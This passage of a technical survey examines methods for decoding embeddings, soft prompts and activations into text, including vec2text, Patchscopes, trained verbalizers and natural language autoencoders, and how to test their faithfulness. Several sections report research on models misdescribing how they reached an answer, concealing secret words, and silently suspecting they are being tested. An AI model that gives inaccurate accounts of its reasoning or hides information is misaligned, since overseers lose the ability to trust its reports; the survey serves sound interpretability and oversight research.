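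Elaasar and Lopes didn't score names or numbers separately, so we can't tell from their high similarity scores whether the same holds for commercial embeddings. One of their illustrative examples asks about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults. The reconstruction asks about symptoms and treatment instead, and it would look normal to someone who hadn't seen the original. The error is easier to spot in their code example, where the body of a short function for adding two numbers became "return return", which isn't valid code. (This snippet is too short to have been part of the test.) The lower scores for code therefore don't make those reconstructions more misleading, because a reader can often see that something is wrong.

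The remedy is to use the re-embedding check strictly. Someone who doubts the dose in the invented example can combine 20 doses with 10 similar first names and embed all 200 sentences. If the vector is clean and the embedding model is the right one, the original should have a cosine of 1.00 with the vector, within rounding error, and the others slightly less. Morris and colleagues treat a cosine of exactly 1 as proof that the text is the original. This assumes that two texts practically never share an embedding, and they found no sign of shared embeddings in their experiments.

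A near match is much weaker evidence than an exact match that the decoded words are right. In their tests, few reconstructions combined a high similarity with very different words, but the decoder had been trained to write natural text. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) searched for documents that would mislead a search engine, and found nonsensical ones whose embeddings were similar to those of real documents. Vec2text also selects guesses by their similarity, so a high similarity is partly a result of the search and not independent evidence that the words are right.

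According to the overview in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), a newer method called Zero2Text needs no training on the target model, but every method the overview covers requires either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) presents a method that avoids repeated re-embedding. This saves computation but also removes the check that re-embedding provides along the way, so it makes sense to embed the final text at least once.

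### Vectors that no text produced

Inversion also returns text for vectors that have no source. An average is the simplest case. If an embedding model always returns vectors of length 1, then the average of two different embeddings, whose cosine is $c$, has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}} < 1$$

and no text can produce it. One can stretch the average to length 1, but there is still no reason to expect any text to land exactly there.

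The vec2text library includes a direct test, which averages the embeddings of the sentence about the student and the famous opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. With a single guess, the inverter produced text about someone named Morris "in the age of physics, the age of astronomy" that also mentioned a PhD and New York. Neither original mentions physics or astronomy. The inverter presumably added them because it had to connect a doctoral student with a list of ages.

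With 20 corrections and the wider search, the text decoded from a vector halfway between the same two embeddings no longer mentioned physics or astronomy. It was close to the two originals joined together, with the student first and a garbled version of Dickens after. It probably describes the average better, but it isn't a source text either. This is a single example, and the library doesn't report how similar the decoded text's embedding was to the average.

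Vectors nearer to the student's sentence decoded to exactly that sentence, even when they were 20% of the way towards Dickens. If the two embeddings have length 1 and a cosine of at least zero, a vector 20% of the way along has a cosine of at least 0.97 with the student's embedding. So regions of vectors can decode to the same sentence, much as many vectors share a nearest token. Decoding a vector to a perfect sentence doesn't show that the sentence produced the vector, or that the vector contains nothing else.

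Adding noise to an embedding also produces a vector without a source text. GTR-base embeddings have 768 numbers, so noise of 0.01 per number adds a vector about 0.28 long. For an embedding of length 1, this would lower the cosine between the noisy vector and the original to about 0.96. The original text is probably still the best description of the noisy vector, but the ordinary inverter usually failed to find it. The inverter's result therefore depends on the direction a vector has moved as well as the distance, although one example of mixing is not enough to compare mixing with noise properly.

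Some researchers deliberately invert averaged embeddings. *Vec2Summ* (2025) decodes the average embedding of a document collection into a summary, and also samples points around the average to get more varied text. A summary has no single correct wording, and readers can check it against the documents, but a fluent sentence in the summary is not evidence that any document contains that claim.

Other researchers want to explain what a search system is looking for. *Interpreting Conversational Dense Retrieval by Rewriting-Enhanced Inversion of Session Embedding* (2024) uses vec2text to turn a conversation's embedding into readable text. For this purpose, a short query that retrieves the same documents would be more useful than a word-for-word copy of the conversation.

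There seems to be no published test of vec2text on a vector trained directly for some effect in an embedding model's space. Re-embedding the decoded text would still help, because it would measure how far the text's embedding is from the vector. At a cosine of 0.9, for instance, the part of the vector that the text misses would be 44% as long as the vector. But re-embedding wouldn't show whether a closer text exists, or whether the vector's effect depends on the missing part. Someone who trained a vector to retrieve certain documents would also need to check whether the decoded text retrieves them.

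### Distinct prompts, distinct states

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely give a language model different internal states, so a state can identify the prompt that produced it. The structure of the proof shows why this doesn't extend to optimized vectors.

Take two different prompts $s$ and $s'$. Let $r(s; \theta)$ be the model's state at the last token of $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, and define

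$$h(\theta) = \|r(s; \theta) - r(s'; \theta)\|^2$$

The two prompts collide only if $h(\theta) = 0$. The usual components of a language model make $h$ a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. The prompts therefore almost surely don't collide at random initial weights, and ordinary training doesn't make them collide.

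In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of states among 100,000 prompts was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last, both well above the 0.000001 threshold for calling two states identical.

The theorem guarantees that different prompts produce different states, but not every possible state has to come from a prompt. Imagine a model with only three possible prompts, whose states are the numbers 0, 1 and 3. No prompt produces 2.2. The paper's algorithm for recovering prompts, SIPIT, tolerates errors smaller than half the smallest gap between candidates, or 0.5 here. It could therefore recover the third prompt from 2.9, which is 0.1 from that prompt's state. The guarantee doesn't cover 2.2, which is 0.8 from the nearest state, but forcing an answer would still return the third prompt.

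Steered activations are a real case of this. Mishra and colleagues found that the tokens nearest to them spelled out the original prompt and left out the steering. Stronger steering didn't help, because it moved the activations further from the original prompt without making them match other tokens. They also prove that a specially chosen steering vector can't solve the problem, because even if it makes the state at one position equal to that of another prompt, the states at the next position almost surely differ.

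**Soft prompts also lose the guarantee that different inputs give different states**, because the theorem assumes that the input consists of tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are invertible only under this restriction. A search over arbitrary input vectors for one that reproduces a model's output may return a vector that does not resemble the original input at all.

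Counting dimensions leads to the same conclusion for the last token's state. In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 adjustable numbers, but the state at the last token has only 4,096. Any continuous function from the larger space to the smaller one must send some different points to the same place, so some different soft prompts must produce exactly the same last state. No method could tell from that state alone which of them the model received.

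## Asking a model to describe a vector in sentences

Vec2text needs a decoder trained for each embedding model. A language model already turns vectors into text, so one can also insert a vector into a second run of the model and have it write a description. A description can state how several concepts relate, which a list of tokens can't. But the model will write fluent text even when it can't interpret the vector.

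### Patching a vector into another prompt

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the general form of this method. A researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves the activation $h^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$. The researcher then runs the model on a target prompt that contains a placeholder, and overwrites the placeholder's activation at some layer $\ell^*$:

$$x^{\ell^*} \leftarrow h^{\ell}$$

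The remaining layers run as usual, and the model continues the text. For example, the target prompt for reading the "spider" activation could be "oak: a kind of tree; Paris: a city in France; x:", and the model might continue with "an animal with eight legs". "Animal" probably comes from the activation, but "eight legs" may come from what the model learned about spiders in training.

*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2025) applies the method to soft prompts, in a version called InSPEcT. Each target prompt describes a few other tasks, such as sorting emails into spam and not spam, and ends with one x for each vector of the soft prompt. InSPEcT patches the soft prompt's activations into the x's, and the model continues the pattern by describing one more task.

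They used the same five classification tasks as Khashabi and colleagues and trained 12 soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors for each task. They left TREC out of the results because both the prompts and the descriptions were poor. For the other tasks, they scored each description in two ways. Class Rate is the share of the task's labels that appear in the description, and ROUGE-1 measures its word overlap with 8 to 10 reference descriptions. ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the ratings of four graduate students.

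The best descriptions named every label and had a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 to 0.9. For a soft prompt trained on film reviews, one read "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Descriptions also became more accurate as the soft prompts got better at their tasks. This is good evidence that the descriptions depend on the vectors, because descriptions that came only from the target prompt would be equally accurate for trained and barely trained soft prompts. With an empty target prompt, the model still produced relevant labels, though less neatly. For news, it listed "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports!" and then added health, fashion and travel, extra labels that Class Rate doesn't penalize.

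Ramati and colleagues describe the trend as growing faithfulness, but both scores compare the description with the task, not with what the soft prompt does. A faithful description of a badly trained prompt might not match the task. Descriptions can also leave out labels that the model still uses. In the five-class version of the film reviews, they often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral", but the model answered "terrible" for 43% of the terrible reviews.

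Ramati and colleagues don't intend the descriptions to be used as prompts, but they tried one for each of three tasks. Replacing the soft prompt with the description lowered accuracy from 90% to 75% on film reviews, from 96% to 62% on subjectivity, and from 95% to 8% on news, where guessing would give 25%. The news description only listed topics and didn't tell the model to choose one, so the model may have written something other than a label.

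**The choice of layers is a bigger problem for anyone with an unfamiliar soft prompt.** An 8-billion-weight Llama model has 32 layers, which makes 1,024 pairs of source and target layers. Kongsomjit and colleagues found that most pairs gave nonsense. To use InSPEcT as a baseline, they searched for the pair whose descriptions best matched the correct one. This search requires knowing the correct description already, and the best of 1,024 attempts can match partly by luck. When they chose a pair using some classification tasks and applied it to new ones, InSPEcT recovered none of the labels.

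### Finding a shortcut in a soft prompt

Ramati and colleagues also used InSPEcT to look for unwanted features. They trained ten soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset in which the model must label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some words in SNLI are associated with certain labels for reasons unrelated to the task, so a model can learn to rely on them. They changed the target prompt to ask which features distinguish the labels.

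Early in training, the words that an earlier study had linked to such shortcuts started to appear more often in the descriptions, while common words and randomly chosen words became slightly less frequent. Ramati and colleagues then checked whether the model relied on the words by measuring its bias. If one sentence follows from another in 65% of the examples containing "outside", and the model says it does in 70% of them, the bias is 5 points. The bias was generally positive when the word appeared in the description and centered on zero when it didn't.

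This test is more informative than the comparison with task descriptions because it connects the words to the model's mistakes. The reported p-value of about 3 in 100 billion probably overstates the certainty, since many data points are successive versions of the same ten prompts. The researchers also started with a list of suspicious words. An auditor without one would have to notice the important words among all the others.

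### A translator trained on soft prompts

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained models to translate soft prompts into text. This required thousands of soft prompts with known meanings, so they built two collections of tasks and trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each task. One collection has 5,500 synthetic classification tasks, each with five related labels such as "star, comet, galaxy, planet, nebula". The other has 635 language tasks that are more varied and have written instructions. For each collection, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to produce a task's labels or instruction from its soft prompt.

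On new synthetic tasks, the first translator recovered 80% of the labels. When the labels were five kinds of medicine, it named four correctly but gave "antiseptic" instead of "antipyretic". A translator trained only on sets of related labels can guess the fifth from the other four, and the guess looks as convincing as the rest.

For the varied tasks, they used the translations as prompts and again scored the model's answers by word overlap with the correct ones. The soft prompts scored about 0.70 and the translations 0.22, or roughly 32% of the soft prompts' score, compared with 13% for InSPEcT. The translations also worked on a different model, GPT-4o mini, as one would expect of ordinary language.

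Two details qualify the 32% figure. The original instructions scored only slightly higher than the translations, so most of the gap comes from what the soft prompts do beyond the written task, perhaps including the exact form of the answers. But Kongsomjit and colleagues generated ten translations for each task and kept the one that did best on training examples, which someone who received a soft prompt without its data couldn't do. About 84% of the selected translations did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task.

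When the second translator fails, nothing in its output shows the error. It translated a prompt for rating film reviews as an instruction to sort sentences into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO". For the subjectivity task, its translation had both labels right but described the texts as Amazon reviews of food products.

Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that the translator learns to describe the task but not how the soft prompt solves it. This limits the translator's use in audits. Because its training rewards the official task description, it would most likely translate a resume-ranking prompt with a hidden bias as an instruction to rank resumes, without mentioning the bias.

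### Training the prompt to fit into a sentence

One can also train the soft prompt, rather than the translator, so that the model can describe it. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* tests this on Gemma 3 4B with prompts of four vectors. The first prompt, trained to imitate the effect of "Be concise," closed 97% of the gap between the model's usual predictions and its predictions with the written instruction. When asked what the prompt meant, the model mentioned conciseness in one answer and gave others such as "Rewrite."

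A different problem came up with a prompt for answering in Spanish. The model wrote all its descriptions in Spanish, but none of them mentioned the instruction to use Spanish. The vectors were still influencing the model while it wrote, so it followed the instruction instead of describing it. The same can happen with any vector that affects how a model writes.

The project then trained the vectors inside short frames such as "Be ___." and "You should ___.", so that they had to take the place of a word or phrase. The new prompt for conciseness closed 99% of the gap. The model described it as "Be concise." and described the new Spanish prompt as "Please respond in Spanish."

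As a second check, the project used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into features people can label. The written instruction to be concise activated 532 features in a middle layer. The ordinary soft prompt activated 5 of these, and the framed one activated 36, including features for brevity. This is a clear improvement, but the framed prompt still lacked most of the instruction's features.

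The most difficult target was a steering vector that made the model write dark literary prose and had no corresponding written instruction. The framed prompt closed 66% of the gap, compared with 76% for the ordinary one. The model's descriptions included "Emulate J.G. Ballard" and "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos." The first is a fair description of the style, but Iaeb Jagthos doesn't seem to exist. A frame like "Be ___" needs a person or a quality to complete it, and the model apparently made up a person.

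These results cover three targets on one small model. Frames help only if one controls the training, and they aren't always necessary, since the model could usually name the animal behind Hu and colleagues' ordinary soft prompts.

### Decoders trained to answer questions

Training also helps with activations. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several methods could answer questions about a short text's gist and details from its last activation, scoring the answers from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, Patchscopes scored 0.03, while two trained decoders, Activation Oracles and LatentQA, scored 0.42 and 0.48.

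Both decoders are fine-tuned copies of the model that produced the activations. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an Activation Oracle's training tasks include answering questions about a hidden system prompt, answering yes/no questions, and predicting the tokens before or after the activation. Researchers know the right answer for each task, usually because it is in the text.

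*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) adds a step that lets people check an answer. An encoder reduces the activation at each token to 16 of 32,768 learned concepts, without receiving the question. A decoder then answers the question from those concepts alone. The two first train together to predict the next 16 tokens of ordinary text, then the decoder trains on questions about what the model assumes about a user.

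One test gave Llama-3.1-8B a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a question about a large prime number. When asked how it got the answer, the model usually described a clever method instead. The concept decoder and LatentQA revealed the shortcut far more often than the model did. Huang and colleagues had confirmed that the model couldn't answer without the shortcut, so the decoders were right that the model had used it. But they read the activations of the message that contained the shortcut, so their output may only have reflected that the message offered one.

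The concepts can provide evidence for a surprising answer, but that evidence is sometimes weak. After the model refused harmful requests, Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself. The decoder mentioned legal liability in about half the cases. A concept whose label includes "mentions of legal or formal contexts" was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. But the label also covers full stops and references to future events, and without the figure for harmless requests, it's hard to tell whether the concept has anything to do with refusing.

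Their other example is stronger. The model often incorrectly ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and the decoder's descriptions included dates and times in about 30% of such comparisons. Date-related concepts were active in over 90% of them, and earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing date-related neurons.

The decoder can also describe some vectors that no text produced. When Huang and colleagues added concept vectors to the model's activations on the message "Hi.", the decoder named the concepts much more often than LatentQA or the model itself did, even though the decoder had never trained on steered activations.

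### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Nobody knows the right answer to a question about what a model is thinking but not saying. Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The verbalizer $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and the reconstructor $R$ turns the text alone back into an activation. Training minimizes

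$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(V(h))\|^2$$

The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always returning the average activation. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

A good score on new activations guarantees that the text carries information about them. If the verbalizer ignored the activation, the reconstructor could do no better than return the average, so the score would be zero at best. A good score doesn't guarantee that the text is true. Suppose that $\sigma$ swaps "dogs" and "bread" wherever they occur in a text. If the verbalizer applies this swap to its output and the reconstructor undoes it, then

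$$R\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(V(h)))\big) = R(V(h))$$

The reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but every text about dogs is now described as being about bread. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same point, that a sentence can contain enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

In practice, the way training starts keeps the text close to ordinary meanings. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many text snippets, and both copies learn to match these summaries with activations. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to this style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information isn't mainly in odd word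 choices. But translation wouldn't reveal a consistent swap of "dogs" and "bread", because the French text would contain the same swap.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tests the effect of a bad starting point. It compares two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on Claude's normal summaries and one on summaries that Claude deliberately made false.

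| Starting summaries | Variance explained after training | True claims before main training | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders rebuild activations almost equally well, but one makes true claims roughly ten times as often as the other, though most of its claims are still false. Training to rebuild the activation made the normal version less truthful. Part of the explanation may be that both versions usually quote the last token correctly, which helps a lot with reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on the part of the summaries about the last token reached 0.67. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual data, so a larger autoencoder might do better.

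Training removed some content that was useless for reconstruction. When every starting summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. But training does little to correct a false claim that helps identify the activation.

### Editing a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related words to match, rebuilt activations from both versions of the description, and added the difference to the model's activation. In about half the attempts, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

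In another test, they changed a description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and the model chose odd numbers more often. The edited words didn't name the answer this time, so the vector didn't simply promote a word from the description. But the setting is fragile, and the effect doesn't seem to appear through Anthropic's public interface.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the description captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld point out that the added vector may have the same effect as telling the model in the prompt that even numbers bring a penalty. Both experiments also test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. If the reconstructor can turn "mouse" into a vector that makes the model more likely to mention mice, the edit could work even if the original description was wrong. Editing descriptions that never mentioned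 rabbits would show how much the original description matters.

Autoencoders can describe some differences between activations, which makes them relevant to steering vectors. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of models trained to conceal a secret word with those of the original models. The descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of the models. When they built activations from analogies by adding and subtracting words, the descriptions mostly named the target but rarely the subtracted word. A description of a steering vector might likewise name what the vector adds and omit what it removes.

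### How often descriptions are invented

The main objection to all of these methods is that the describing model can confabulate. It can produce a claim because the question suggests it, because its training rewards such claims, or because it has information that the vector doesn't contain.

The question can affect a decoder's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering decoders, and simple changes in the questions' wording shifted the decoders' scores by up to 10%. When they asked one decoder why a model had answered as it did about bypassing electronic locks, the answer was a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They argue that unprompted descriptions are better evidence because the researcher hasn't suggested an answer.

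Zhao and colleagues provide figures on the influence of training. They took activations from 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes and asked for details. UAV is their group's earlier decoder. AVPO, their new method, first writes a text without knowing the question, and another model then answers from that text.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Correct sex | Age within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
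| UAV | 8% | 87% | 100% | 32% |
| Activation Oracle | 1% | 99% | 99% | 33% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 100% | 39% |
| AVPO, before final training | 0% | 6% | 96% | 49% |
| AVPO, after final training | 3% | 10% | 70% | 27% |
| No text or activation | 0% | 0% | 70% | 20% |

The first three decoders were trained only on questions that had an answer, and in the main experiment they answered nearly every question. They got almost every patient's sex right, so they were reading information from the activations, but they gave names in the same way whether or not they could read the names there. A reader who checked only the sex would trust the names too much.

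AVPO mostly leaves the name out, which is safer but no more informative. Training that improves a describer on one kind of content can also make it worse on another. AVPO's final training rewards texts that preserve the gist, details, names and numbers of the original. This raised its score for recognizing the purpose of harmful requests from 0.64 to 0.77, but lowered its accuracy on the patients' sex to no better than answering without any information.

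The describing model's own knowledge is harder to detect because it often leads to true statements. Suppose an activation contains "France" and the describing model outputs "The model is thinking of a country whose capital is Paris." The model under study may never have learned that fact. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions often reflect the knowledge of the describing model more than that of the model under study. In controlled tests where the two models had different knowledge, the describing model could fail to report what only the model under study had learned.

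Natural language autoencoders also invent details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's finding that, for the Claude Opus 4.6 version, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 7.6% for Qwen because different models judged the claims.

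Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise reading the descriptions for themes. They found that false claims usually stay close to the text's subject. For a text about Korean history, for example, a description named a real historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true. Removing a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging single claims.

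The researchers treat the descriptions as hypotheses and look for other evidence. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This gave the researchers something to check, and they found training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

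Their accuracy figures cover only claims about the input text. Claims about what the model believes are harder to check. The starting summaries encourage such claims, because the researchers asked Claude to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that this "inevitably introduces unknown biases". Repetition is also weaker evidence for these claims, since a verbalizer with a habit of making them would repeat them at every token.

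The most important example is whether a model suspects that it is being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one description that mentioned a test, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected one. Such descriptions became less common or stayed equally common when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. This is evidence that the descriptions follow some real difference between tests and ordinary use. But as Šekrst and Geld argue, the descriptions would change in the same way if the activation encoded only that a prompt looks artificial or has the format of a benchmark.

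## Testing a readout before relying on it

Readers can't tell from decoded words alone whether they are faithful, so a readout needs tests that it could fail. The tests below are listed in the order to run them. None is enough alone, and each supports a different conclusion.

### Writing down the claim

Before decoding anything, it helps to write down the claim, the layer, the number of tokens to read and the result that would count against the claim. The four claims that a readout can suggest need different evidence:

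| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The vector lies near this word | Its distance from the word, compared with the distances between real tokens |
| The vector disposes the model to output this word | The word becomes more likely when the vector is present |
| The model uses this concept in a given task | Removing or swapping the concept changes the answers to match |
| These words describe all that the vector does | The words alone have the same effect on many kinds of input |

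Fixing the layer in advance matters because a search through many layers will often find a suspicious word by chance. Suppose such a word has a 1% chance of appearing by accident in the list for any one layer. Over 30 independent layers, its chance of appearing at least once is $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or 26%. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 1%.

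Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, shows how to guard against this when choosing steering vectors. Raj selected each vector's layer and strength on one set of data, then tested them unchanged on another. With a maximum allowed loss of one percentage point on three standard tests of ability, only 37.5% of the selected settings passed on the new data. A readout's settings also need to be chosen on one set of data and tested on another.

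### Putting the words in the vector's place

The substitution test replaces the vector with its decoded text and measures how much of the effect remains:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{text} - \text{none}}{\text{vector} - \text{none}}$$

In an invented example, a model sorts film reviews correctly 50% of the time without a prompt, 92% with a soft prompt's vectors, and 54% with the text decoded from them. The decoded text therefore recovers 4 of the 42 percentage points gained with the vectors, or about 10%. Dividing 54 by 92 would give 59%, but most of that is accuracy the model had without any prompt.

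With 1,000 test reviews, the 4-point gain has a margin of error of about 4.4 points if the two accuracies come from separate samples, so the share could be from about zero to 20%. Testing both prompts on the same reviews usually narrows this range. If the vector adds only a point or two, the share means very little because it is calculated by dividing by that small gain.

The "none" baseline should also be a fair comparison, because inserting any text may help a little, as with the vision prompts whose nearest tokens stayed close to a blank space. If an unrelated sentence of the same length scored 53% in the invented example, the decoded words would account for only 1 of the remaining 39 points, or about 3%.

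A high share is evidence that the text does roughly what the vector does on this task, for inputs like those in the test. It doesn't show that the two work the same way. Two prompts that are each 90% accurate at sorting reviews into two classes could make mistakes on different reviews, and so disagree on up to 20% of all the reviews. Comparing their answers one by one is therefore more informative than comparing averages. The test also has to include inputs where an unwanted effect might appear, such as resumes from a group that a ranking prompt might disadvantage.

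A low share rules out the fourth claim but not the others. Decoded words can correctly name a task and still make a poor prompt, as when InSPEcT's description of a news task only listed the topics. Such words are worth rewriting as a proper instruction and testing again, with new data for the final score. For a sentence embedding, the equivalent test is to re-embed the decoded text.

### Changing the concept inside the model

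To test a claim that the model uses a concept, the next step is to remove or swap the concept's direction during a task. The prediction should be specific, because an answer that merely becomes wrong could result from general damage. If the question is how many legs an animal has, for example, replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6.

The usual control repeats the intervention with random directions of the same length. If these have as much effect as the decoded direction, the intervention says nothing about the concept. But the control is easy to pass, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is at nearly a right angle to almost everything the model uses. Nor does equal length guarantee an equal disturbance. For a small change of size $c$ along a direction $v$, the change in the model's output distribution is approximately

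$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Two directions of the same length can differ greatly in $v^\top F v$.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore scaled every direction until it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. They tested a steering vector that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with the user regardless of the truth. On average over 128 test items, it shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 logits. They compared it with 320 directions of each of three kinds:

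| Comparison directions | Effect that 5% of them exceeded | Number that beat the vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random mixtures of the eight directions along which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| The vector rebuilt with random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

For the last kind, they took the same pairs of examples used to produce the steering vector and randomly chose which example in each pair to label sycophantic. Four of the 320 directions this produced beat the real vector, which gives a p-value of 5/321, or 1.6%. They had set the threshold at 1% in advance, so the vector failed the test.

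The failure is less damaging than it appears, because all four directions had a cosine of at least 0.80 with the real vector, so the control was partly a comparison between the vector and near copies of itself. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how closely each control resembles the vector being tested. Averages can hide the problem, because randomly signed directions point away from the vector as often as towards it, so their average effect will be close to zero even if a few match it.

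Their vector's effect also varied a good deal across items. At least seven of the 128 moved the wrong way by 1.5 logits or more, so the average effect alone wouldn't justify a claim about each item.

Raj's results are more favorable to steering vectors. Across seven behaviors and four models, the vectors had clearly larger effects than random directions, directions made from shuffled labels, and directions matched for disturbance.

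*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses two further controls. One replaces the vector with another task's vector, rescaled to the same length. This is a stricter test than a random direction, because the model is known to respond to task vectors. The other reduces the intervention to the size of the normal change between a prompt with correct examples and one with shuffled examples. A direction that works only at many times its natural size may not matter in ordinary use.

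When the decoded concept is supposed to be an intermediate step, it is also useful to compare swapping the concept with swapping the final answer, because the concept's direction may already contain some of the answer. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports that on two-step factual questions in Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, perhaps because the questions were too easy. When swapping the answer works better, a successful swap of the concept is weak evidence that the model reasoned in two steps.

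An intervention that passes these controls supports the third claim for the task and size of change tested. It doesn't support the fourth, because the vector may have effects that the task doesn't measure.

### Decoding vectors that should give nothing

The next tests measure how good a readout looks when there is nothing to find. The simplest is to decode random vectors of the same length as the real one and have people judge all the word lists without knowing which is real. If they find themes in the random lists as often as in the real one, the theme in the real list is not evidence of what the vector means.

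A stricter version of the test uses an untrained model with the same design but random weights. Its activations still depend on the input, but it hasn't learned any concepts. If a describer trained on these activations does nearly as well as one trained on the real model's activations, the descriptions probably come from the input text and the describer's own knowledge of language.

Vectors from other tasks show whether the words are specific. Take ten soft prompts, give the decoded words to someone who hasn't seen the prompts' training data, and ask that person to match them one to one with a shuffled list of the ten tasks. Guessing gives one correct match on average, however many tasks there are. For ten tasks, the chance of $k$ or more correct matches is close to

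$$1 - \frac{1}{e}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{1}{j!}$$

which is 8% for three matches and 1.9% for four. The prompts should have the same starting tokens, or the reader could match them by words that were there before training. The tasks should also be fairly similar, since telling film reviews from multiplication requires very little information. The arithmetic prompts that all decoded to one musical symbol would fail this test at once.

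If a readout passes, its words carry some information about the task. They may still be mostly wrong, because a reader could match a description to its task from one correct detail.

**Trained decoders need a further control, because they can learn the task themselves.** In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this for probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a verb. These tags follow no rule of language, so a probe can only learn them by memorizing each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

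| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task. But the large network can learn random tags almost as well, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a common way of keeping networks from memorizing, didn't reliably help. The control also changed how ELMo's layers compared. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0.

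One control for a decoder that writes text is to train a second copy on the same vectors with their descriptions shuffled. Nadaf used this kind of control for the small network trained to find answers in unsteered activations. On object colors, where ten guesses cover nearly all the possible answers, the network scored 82% to 88% across the six models, but the version trained on shuffled answers scored 88% to 99%.

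*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where a control task gave the wrong result. The paper's method, which probes a model by training a prompt for it, scored 74% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. By that measure, it looked like the least selective probe, although another experiment in the same paper had shown the opposite.

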